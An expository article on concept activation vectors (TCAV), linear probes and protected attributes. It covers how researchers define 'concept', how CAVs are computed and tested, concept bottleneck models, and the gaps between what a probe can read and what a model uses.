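# Concept activation vectors and the meaning of "concept" in interpretability and fairness research

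## Activations, linear classifiers and protected attributes

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents an idea a person has named, such as "striped" or "female". To make one, researchers collect inputs with and without the idea, record the network's activations for each, and fit a direction that points from the inputs without the idea towards those with it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs to test whether a classifier's output is sensitive to an idea the tester chooses. The method belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. It also matters to fairness research because the idea can be a person's sex, race or age.

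An idea, the labels people attach to examples of it, and the direction fitted to those labels are separate things. Much of the dispute over CAVs concerns what happens when they don't correspond.

### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network transforms its input in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, which is the input's activation at that layer. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). The network's last main block outputs a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, or 100,352 in all. These numbers fix a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Distance, direction and angle are calculated in this space by the same arithmetic as on paper.

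Two dimensions are enough to show that arithmetic. Suppose the last layer before the output produces only two numbers, and that a picture of a zebra has the activation (3, 1). The network turns this into one raw score per class, the logit. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write this last step as

logit = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights for the class, *b* is a constant, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add". If the class "zebra" has weights (2, −1) and constant 0.5, its logit is 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. If "horse" has weights (1, 1) and constant 0, its logit is 4. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the two logits into probabilities, here about 82% for zebra and 18% for horse.

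A gradient records how fast an output changes as each number it depends on changes. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to this activation is (2, −1), so raising the first number by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. The gradient also gives the rate of change in any other direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the rate is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 raises the logit by 0.04. At the last layer, the gradient is the class's weights and is the same for every picture. At earlier layers, non-linear steps lie between the activation and the logit, so the gradient differs from one picture to the next.

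### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier sorts points into two groups by whether a weighted sum of their coordinates, plus a constant, is above zero. For example, a classifier that separates striped from unstriped pictures might have weights (3, 4) and constant −10. The activation (3, 1) scores 9 + 4 − 10 = 3, so the classifier labels it striped. The activation (1, 1) scores −3 and is labeled unstriped.

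The points that score zero form the boundary. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane in more, but all of them can be called separating planes. The weight vector is always perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, (2, 1) and (−2, 4) both lie on the boundary, and the step from one to the other is (−4, 3). This step is at a right angle to the weight vector (3, 4) because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Moving along the plane therefore doesn't change the score, while moving in the direction of the weight vector raises it fastest. Scaled to length one, the weight vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction along which the zebra logit rose at a rate of 0.4. A CAV test is this same calculation carried out in a real network.

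### Probes, and what a model encodes but may not use

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a model's activations without changing the model. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached linear probes to successive layers of image classifiers and trained each probe to predict the picture's class. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block, decreasing at almost every step. The layers had rearranged the information about the picture so that a flat boundary could separate the classes. They could not have added any information, since each layer computes only from the output of the one before it.

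The label can be one the model was not built to predict. A researcher can freeze a model that detects disease in chest X-rays and train a probe to predict the patient's sex from its activations. Researchers usually keep such probes linear, partly because a more flexible probe can memorise its training examples. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and compared a probe's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the real ones. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' success came from memorisation.

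A probe that passes this check shows that the model encodes the label, in the sense that the label can be recovered from its activations. It does not show whether the model uses the label, so that changing that information would change the output. Alain and Bengio's own results gave reason for caution. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, even though the network had not yet learned anything.

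In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can detect a property that a model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in those models' activations. For one model design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on an equal amount of ordinary text and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training. When the researchers started a model of the same design from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to 61.4%. A model can therefore encode a property simply because the embeddings it started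 with contained it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the vector that summarizes the image, but copying that vector at those layers left the model's answer unchanged. A probe could read little about the total from the activations at the positions of individual shapes, yet copying those activations changed the answer. The study used one small model and synthetic images of black shapes, but it shows that activations can affect a model's answer even when a probe performs poorly on them.

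Language models show similar gaps. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had just answered incorrectly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations read by a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many component features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the gap.

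Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov reports an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who nudged a language model's activations in the direction a probe indicated and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. But a good probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's word predictions depended on it. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that probes and CAVs are both useful for auditing, but that neither generally gives causal evidence about what a model does with a concept.

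### Protected attributes and two measures of fairness

The difference between encoding a label and using it matters in practice when the label is a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status as examples. Some papers use the term "sensitive attribute" instead.

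Hardt and colleagues consider it ineffective to withhold a protected attribute from a model ("fairness through unawareness"), because other features, called proxies, often predict the attribute. For instance, a model may be able to infer race from a postcode. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern about medical images in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. A disease detector may encode a patient's race or sex and use it to make predictions because it was correlated with disease in historical data. They say it is unclear how anyone can establish whether a detector does this.

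Researchers more often measure fairness from the outside, by comparing decisions across groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of a favourable decision. If *Ŷ* = 1 means that a lender approves a loan and *A* records which of two groups the applicant belongs to, the condition is

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1).

Approving 45 of 100 applicants in each group satisfies it, and approving 60 in one and 30 in the other does not.

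Equalised odds brings in the true outcome *Y*, here whether the applicant would repay. Among people who would repay, the approval rate must be the same in both groups, and it must also be the same among people who would not. In symbols,

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

The two conditions can conflict, as a comparison of three lenders shows. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay.

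| Lender | Approved: group 0 / group 1 | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would not | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts perfectly | 60% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | Equalised odds |
| Approves 45 from each group | 45% / 45% | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | Demographic parity |
| Errs at the same rate in both groups | 52% / 31% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | Equalised odds |

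The lender with the fixed number of approvals turns away 15 people in group 0 who would have repaid, and lends to 15 in group 1 who will default. Hardt and colleagues likewise object that demographic parity permits careless selection in one group as long as the totals match, and that it can rule out a perfect forecast. Equalised odds always allows a perfect forecast, but it depends heavily on the record of *Y*. If unequal treatment produced that record, the measure carries the inequality over.

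Neither measure uses information from inside the model. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership. They prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations in which the attribute is related to the outcome in different ways, even though people may judge the fairness of those situations differently. An auditor who wants to know how an attribute affects a decision therefore needs other evidence, and activations are one possible source.

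### From heatmaps to concept vectors

Before CAVs, a common way to explain an image classifier was the pixel heatmap, or saliency map. It uses the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel to mark the pixels where a small change would affect the logit most. A heatmap of a doctor's photograph may highlight the face, but it does not show whether the model responds to the person's sex, age, expression or something else in the same place.

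Kim and colleagues found that people struggled with heatmaps even on an easier question. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, then tested each network on pictures without words to find out whether it relied on the picture or the word. Fifty people studied heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the word were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

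Two lines of work suggested an alternative. Alain and Bengio had found that linear classifiers could extract so much information from a network's layers, and Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had found a direction for gender in word embeddings. They took ten pairs such as she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and computed the direction that best accounted for the ten differences. Occupations' positions along the she–he line correlated moderately with American crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped they were (a rank correlation of 0.51). The ten differences were not parallel, because words have other meanings, as when a regulator "grandfathers" an old rule, and each pair has its own associations. Even this early gender direction was therefore a compromise among the pairs the researchers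 had chosen.

Kim and colleagues combined linear probing with gradients. They took the vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's separating plane and used the gradient to measure how a class's logit changes along that vector. The same paper connects the method to fairness. It gives gender as an example of a concept a user might choose, and notes that curated sets of examples were already available for fairness analysis of gender and protected groups. They also tested gender and race concepts on two widely used image classifiers and found the "female" concept highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender or race among its class labels.

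## What researchers mean by "concept"

Kim and colleagues let the tester's photographs define the concept, so they could test "female" on networks that had no such class. Other researchers use "concept" to mean a word, a pattern that an algorithm finds in a network, or a column of labels in a dataset. Barez and colleagues complain that the literature uses the term inconsistently. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) finds that machine-learning researchers are too vague about the term to offer testable hypotheses.

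Freiesleben distinguishes two ways to define a concept. An extensional definition identifies all the things the concept covers, such as every metro system in the world for "metro". An intensional definition lists the properties a thing must have, such as a stem and roots for a tree. A CAV is built from a few of the things a concept covers, and its user hopes that the network will respond to the right property.

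### Examples, words and labels

Kim and colleagues describe two spaces. The machine's space, *E*<sub>m</sub>, has dimensions for input features and activations. The human space, *E*<sub>h</sub>, has vectors for the ideas people understand, and nobody has a full list of these. An interpretation is a function

*g* : *E*<sub>m</sub> → *E*<sub>h</sub>

that translates from one to the other. Kim and colleagues expect *g* to be imperfect, since it may miss parts of what the machine computes and can't cover every human idea. Because no one can write down *E*<sub>h</sub>, the tester defines one piece of it with example inputs. For "curly", these could be pictures of hairstyles and textures. Some of the experiments used only 30 images from a search engine, and the images need not come from the network's training data. The tester alone decides what counts as the concept. The method presupposes that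 the examples share the property the tester has in mind and that a direction in activation space can stand for it.

Yeh and colleagues use the word for something inside the model, loosely defining a concept as a vector that represents the activations of relevant inputs. Been Kim is an author of both papers, so the two usages don't belong to rival groups. But the vector can fail to match the human idea it is meant to represent, because even a badly chosen set of photographs yields a vector.

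Surveys tend to define concepts through language. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that the most common definition is a notion people can describe in words, such as an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. "Fluffy" and "ear" are concepts, and so is "fluffy ear". What counts as a concept then depends on the speakers of a language, and the definition assumes they have words for whatever the model responds to. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also allows visual concepts, which are meaningful parts of an image that may have no verbal description. Lee and colleagues also quote a stricter definition by Poeta and colleagues, under which a concept must matter to the model's decisions.

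In symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, a concept is a logical predicate that is true or false of an object, and its meaning includes its relations to other predicates. For example, a head is part of a person, so a model that detects a head should also conclude that a person is present. The choice of relations affects what a system can infer. If "dog" and "cat" fall under "pet", a system can more easily predict that they appear alongside people than if it groups them by zoological classification. Lee and colleagues consider this approach underexplored in work on neural networks.

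Statistical work can define a concept without using words or relations. *LEACE* (2023) is a paper on concept erasure, which means changing activations so that a concept can no longer be predicted from them. It treats the activation as a random vector *X* and the concept as a random vector *Z*. Their joint distribution specifies how often each label occurs with each activation. If the labels are "female" and "male", *Z* is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The main condition on *Z* is that every category has a probability above zero. Whoever recorded the labels has therefore decided what the concept is, and any recording errors become part of *Z*. The paper gives gender and race as examples of concepts to erase. It acknowledges that the idea of a model "using" *Z* is often vague, and it gives only a necessary condition, which is that the model's output must carry information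 about *Z*.

### Concepts found in a model

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that people may fail to choose the right concepts to test. They write that "a precise definition of a concept is not easy" and list three desired properties instead:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings.
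- Coherency: the examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the model needs the concept to predict the class correctly.

The ACE algorithm looks for candidate concepts in pictures of a single class. It cuts each picture into segments at three levels of detail, resizes the segments and passes them through the network. It then groups segments whose activations are close together and discards outliers. Finally, it ranks the groups by TCAV score, which is the share of the class's pictures for which moving the activations slightly towards the concept raises the class's logit.

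Thirty people tried to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about what to call the groups. On average, 56% described a group with the most common word for it or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can therefore see that a group's images belong together and still disagree about which concept they show. A group's importance also depends on the training pictures. The most important group for the class "basketball" showed players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

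*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for explaining language models, defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model". The software collects activations, finds recurring patterns in them, and only then attaches names, for example by showing a language model the texts that activate each pattern. The trained model therefore determines which concepts there are for people to name. The method succeeds if a user can predict a concept's activation from the input, and the model's output from the concepts. This assumes that the model uses the patterns and that people can understand them.

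Barez and colleagues drop the second requirement. They treat a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that may have no natural description in human language. They use "feature" only for a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, that both predicts a concept and affects the related behaviour. Freiesleben sets two similar conditions. The relevant part of a model must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering that part must change the concept's role in the prediction. A probe's accuracy can support only the first condition.

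Supervised methods start from labelled examples, while unsupervised methods look for patterns without concept labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the choice as one between control and discovery, since an unsupervised method can find concepts nobody thought of but its user can't control what it finds. Unsupervised methods still rely on human judgement, because someone has to name the results.

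### A causal account of shared concepts

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines concepts relative to a human observer. In its causal model, factors in the world (*G*) produce an input such as a photograph. A machine turns the photograph into variables (*M*), and a human observer turns it into concepts (*H*). The observer's concepts need not match the factors in the world. For example, a colour-blind person may not distinguish two wavelengths that both shaped the image. Observers also differ, so "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

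Marconato and colleagues explain how a person's concepts can correspond to a machine's variables by imagining a set of knobs, each of which changes one factor and leaves the others alone. If turning the "size" knob moves one machine variable, the observer can name that variable "size". For the name to transfer, each machine variable must respond to only one factor, and its average value must always rise, or always fall, as that factor increases. A variable that mixes colour and shape fails the first condition, and one that scrambles the order of sizes fails the second. This assumes that someone could, in principle, change one factor without the others. Marconato and colleagues also extend the explanation to concepts that influence one another.

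### Six meanings of "female"

Applied to a classifier of photographs of people, these definitions make the word "female" refer to six different things.

| Definition | What "female" refers to | When it would not qualify as a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Example set (Kim and colleagues) | Photographs of women that the tester collected | The tester can find no examples |
| Word or predicate (Lee and colleagues) | The word, with its relations to "person" and "male" | The language has no way to express it |
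| Coherent, important group (Ghorbani and colleagues) | A cluster of similar image segments that people call "woman" | The segments look unalike, or the model doesn't need them |
| Feature the model uses (Poché and colleagues) | A direction that is active for women and affects the output | The model computes no such feature |
| Random variable (*LEACE*) | A column of recorded labels | Everyone in the data has the same label |
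| Causal variable (Marconato and colleagues) | A cause of how the photograph looks, which an observer can recognise | The observer makes no such distinction |

Defining a concept as a set of examples or a random variable places no condition on the model. Any column with at least two values can be a concept, whether it records sex, race or the day of the week a photograph was taken. This suits fairness audits, because the list of protected attributes comes from law and policy. An auditor can test each attribute and may find that the model's output does not depend on it. But calling a column a concept is not evidence that the network has learned anything corresponding to it.

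Ghorbani and colleagues' importance condition and Poché and colleagues' requirement that the model use the feature can both exclude a protected attribute. If sex has little effect on the predictions, it may not appear among the discovered concepts, even when a probe can read it from the activations. Coherency can also exclude an attribute that does affect the output. For example, people of one religion, or people with disabilities, may share no visual feature that would place their photographs in one cluster. An attribute's absence from ACE's results is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair with respect to it.

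### Fixing the concepts before training

A concept bottleneck model settles the list of concepts in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network to predict human-specified concepts from the input, and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone:

*x* → *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) → *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Here *x* is the input, *ĉ* the list of predicted concepts and *ŷ* the answer. (This *g* is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' map between spaces.) Each training example needs labels for both the concepts and the answer. In one experiment the model predicted ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and used them to grade arthritis. In another it predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and used them to choose among 200 species.

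The version that learned both steps together graded X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441, but it misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training on the labels also made the concepts easier to read. The model's predictions of bird attributes were wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for linear probes trained afterwards on the ordinary network.

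A user can also edit a predicted concept and see how the model's answer changes. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the model's estimate, not the patient's condition. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, changing the predicted swelling may change the predicted arthritis grade, but reducing the real swelling would not cure the arthritis.

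*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) describes these models as forcing a network to use concepts from the user's own conceptual space. Later evidence shows that naming the units is not enough. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers given only the human annotations for each of the same bird photographs identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of the gap may reflect noisy annotations, because a single worker labelled each image. But when the researchers computed each concept score from a small patch of the image, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the extra accuracy had come from cues elsewhere in the image. Even the patch-based scores often relied on the bird's head to predict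 attributes of its wings or tail.

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes in the training labels. If most photographs of a species show females, a marking found only on males is labelled absent for the males too. These labels matched the annotations of individual images only 82% of the time. The mismatch encouraged models to recognise the species and predict its typical attributes, because they could not otherwise score much higher than 82% on the labels.

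The list may also leave out something the task requires. Yeh and colleagues measure the completeness of a set of concepts by how much of the model's accuracy a classifier can recover from the concept scores, with 0 for chance and 1 for full recovery. Suppose a model determines whether an odd number of ten independent properties are present, and each is equally likely to be present or absent. All ten concepts together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the missing property always decides the answer. A bottleneck model with an incomplete list can become more accurate by encoding the missing information in the scores it does have. This is called concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe models trained to report only an object's shape and size, but the object's position could still be inferred from their scores. Similarly, a model whose list omits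 sex could still carry information about sex.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with over 33,000 named concepts. An automated pipeline distilled these concepts from hundreds of millions of tags on documents. The list is far longer than any that Koh and colleagues used, but it is still incomplete, so a separate channel carries the information that the named concepts miss. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

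### Whether examples determine a concept

A finite set of examples always fits more than one idea. Suppose a tester contrasts 50 photographs of long-haired women with 50 of short-haired men. "Female" and "long hair" both sort all 100 correctly, so the photographs alone don't show which one the tester meant. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier that responds only to an animal's colour. Cats and dogs are equally common in its data, but nine in ten cats have white fur and nine in ten dogs have black fur. The vectors for "cat" and for colour may then lie close together, so a TCAV test can wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on "cat".

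In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) connect the problem to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who asked how anyone could interpret a wholly unfamiliar language. A word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature or discomfort, or be used as a metaphor. An interpreter can only narrow the meaning to an equivalence class, the set of interpretations that fit the observations so far equally well. Unsupervised methods face the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues note that even an understandable set of discovered features may not be the only one that fits, and that automatically generated descriptions can score well on random structure.

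Kim and colleagues answer that users can explore and refine a concept as they test it. One way to check a CAV is to sort other pictures by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, which suggests that the vector captured business clothing. They also refit each CAV against many random negative sets and discard it if its scores are inconsistent. This test protects against a meaningless set of examples, but a vector for "long hair" could pass it as easily as one for "female".

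Better examples can separate "female" from "long hair". If the tester replaces ten of the women with short-haired women and ten of the men with long-haired men, "female" still sorts all 100 photographs correctly but "long hair" sorts only 80. Each such change rules out a rival that the tester has thought of. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same. The reply therefore works against any rival for which a suitable test exists. But photographs alone cannot rule out every rival. If the labeller judged sex from appearance, "female" and "looks female to the labeller" may fit every picture equally well, and separating them requires other information, such as how the people in the pictures describe themselves.

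## How examples become a direction and a score

After a tester chooses pictures to represent a concept, a fixed procedure turns them into a vector and then turns the vector into a number between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues designed the procedure for already-trained networks. The tester doesn't alter the network, but must be able to read its activations and compute its gradients. Suppose the concept is "striped" and the tester wants to know whether it matters to the network's predictions for the class "zebra".

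### From pictures to a vector

The tester first chooses a layer, *l*, which splits the network in two. The first part turns an input *x* into an activation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*). The second part, *h*<sub>l,k</sub>, turns that activation into the logit for class *k*. If the layer produces a grid with several numbers at each position, the tester joins the numbers into one list.

The choice of layer matters because some concepts are easier to detect at some layers than at others. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers at successive layers and found that those for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and other complex concepts became more accurate towards the output. Testers therefore often try several layers and report a score for each.

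Next, the tester collects a concept set (photographs of striped things) and a negative set, which is usually a batch of random photographs. For a relative comparison, the negative set can hold other textures, such as dots and meshes. The tester runs both sets through the network, records the activations at layer *l*, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The CAV, *v*, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's separating plane, pointing towards the striped side. Before using the CAV, the tester can check the classifier on pictures held back from training. If the classifier fails on those, there is no evidence that the vector represents stripes.

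### From a vector to a score

The tester now turns to pictures of zebras. The sensitivity of each picture is the rate at which its zebra logit changes as its activation moves a tiny step, *ε*, along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = lim<sub>*ε*→0</sub> [*h*<sub>l,k</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) + *εv*) − *h*<sub>l,k</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*))] / *ε* = ∇*h*<sub>l,k</sub>(*f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*)) · *v*

Here ∇*h* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

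TCAV score = (number of class-*k* inputs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of class-*k* inputs)

For example, take a layer with two numbers, a CAV of (1, 0) and four pictures of zebras.

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.2, −1) | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (−0.1, 2) | −0.1 | No |
| 4 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The second number in each gradient doesn't affect the sensitivity, because the CAV's second number is zero. Picture 3 has the largest gradient of the four, but almost all of it lies at a right angle to the CAV.

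The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If picture 2's sensitivity fell from 0.2 to 0.001, the average sensitivity would drop from 0.25 to about 0.20, but the score would still be 0.75. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for three quarters of the zebra logit, or even that they affect it much. Kim and colleagues note that a tester could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. At the last layer before the logits, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

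### The significance test

Two random sets of photographs also yield a vector and a score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh negative sets, typically 500 times, and collect the scores. If the concept had nothing to do with the class, the vector should point towards higher zebra logits about as often as towards lower ones, and the scores should average 0.5. A two-sided t-test checks whether they do:

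*t* = (mean score − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of runs. The test is two-sided because a score well below 0.5 is informative too: it means that moving towards the concept usually lowers the logit. A Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when someone tests several hypotheses at once, divides the significance threshold by *m* = 2. A threshold of 0.05 thus becomes 0.025.

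In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test rejected the vectors behind that score. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

A small effect can pass the test. Suppose the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. A mean of 0.75 gives *t* ≈ 28, but a mean of 0.53 gives *t* ≈ 3.4, which also passes easily. The test also can't measure how much the scores would vary with other pictures of stripes, because every run uses the same concept set.

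### Classifiers, averages and text

The procedure does not specify which linear classifier to use. Most testers use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. With labels *t* = +1 for the concept set and −1 for the negative set, it charges each picture a penalty of

max(0, 1 − *t*(*w* · *a* + *b*))

which is zero once the activation *a* lies far enough on the correct side. A further penalty keeps the weights *w* small. Logistic regression instead converts *w* · *a* + *b* into a probability and chooses the weights that make the actual labels most probable. Both methods choose the weights that best separate the labels.

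A simpler method skips the classifier and subtracts one average activation from the other:

*v* ∝ mean(*a* | concept set) − mean(*a* | negative set)

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reach this formula by predicting each number in the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. The best-fitting vector is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label. With labels of 0 and 1, this reduces to the difference of means. Borrowing terms from brain imaging, they call this vector a pattern, or Pattern-CAV, and a classifier's weight vector a filter.

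Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of all the pictures from the average of the concept set. This gives the same direction. If the sets contain *n*<sub>c</sub> and *n*<sub>r</sub> pictures and their average activations are *μ*<sub>c</sub> and *μ*<sub>r</sub>, then

*μ*<sub>c</sub> − (*n*<sub>c</sub>*μ*<sub>c</sub> + *n*<sub>r</sub>*μ*<sub>r</sub>) / (*n*<sub>c</sub> + *n*<sub>r</sub>) = [*n*<sub>r</sub> / (*n*<sub>c</sub> + *n*<sub>r</sub>)] (*μ*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*<sub>r</sub>)

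which is the difference of means multiplied by a positive number. Scaling to length one removes that number.

FastCAV's main advantage is speed. It was 46 times faster than an SVM on average. For a layer with 1,049,600 numbers, it computed one vector in about 6 seconds instead of 252, a difference that matters when a test needs hundreds of vectors. The two methods separated unseen pictures about equally well, with accuracy across the layers of ResNet-50 averaging 89% for FastCAV and 87% for the SVM. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept, twice as many as in some of the original experiments.

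*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a difference of means, citing earlier evidence that it is more robust to perturbations than an SVM. The system collects examples automatically by proposing concepts for each class in words, finding and cutting out the matching parts of images, and using the parts that show other concepts as the negative set.

In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues build concept vectors from text descriptions instead of example pictures. They use CLIP, a pair of models that place images and text in a shared space, so that the vector for "red food" lies near the vectors for pictures of red food. They insert the description into templates such as "a photo of" and average the resulting text vectors to get the concept vector. To apply it to another vision model, they train one linear layer to predict CLIP's vector for an image from that model's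 activation for the same image. A tester can then add any number of concepts without further training.

The text vector lies in CLIP's space, not in the space of the model under study. Moayeri and colleagues also tried mapping text vectors into the model's own space, but found this less effective. Their method works well for recognising concepts. On RIVAL10, a dataset with 28 labelled attributes, a linear classifier given only the text-based concept scores identified the object 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for one given the human attribute labels. That result doesn't show that the vectors point in the direction a model's activations move when someone adds a concept to a picture.

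### Why the vectors can disagree

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves activations. Let the concept *c* be +1 when stripes are present and −1 when they are absent, each in half of the pictures. Let *n* be noise, meaning variation that has nothing to do with stripes, such as the brightness of the photograph. Suppose a layer produces two numbers:

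*a*<sub>1</sub> = *c* + *n*  
*a*<sub>2</sub> = *n*

The ideal classifier subtracts *a*<sub>2</sub> from *a*<sub>1</sub>, because *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub> = *c* exactly, so its weight vector points along (1, −1). The weight on *a*<sub>2</sub> only cancels the noise in *a*<sub>1</sub>. If someone adds stripes to a picture and changes nothing else, *a*<sub>1</sub> rises by 2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> stays the same, so the activation moves along (1, 0). The difference of means also points along (1, 0), because the noise averages out.

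Now suppose the gradient of the class logit is (0, −1). The logit then depends only on the noise, so adding stripes cannot change it. With the classifier's vector, scaled to length one, every picture has a sensitivity of about 0.71 and the TCAV score is 1. With the difference of means, every sensitivity is 0. In practice, a difference of means computed from a finite sample would have a small second entry by chance. If the tester drew both sets afresh for each run, the score would be 0 when that entry was positive and 1 when it was negative. The scores would average about 0.5, the value for no effect.

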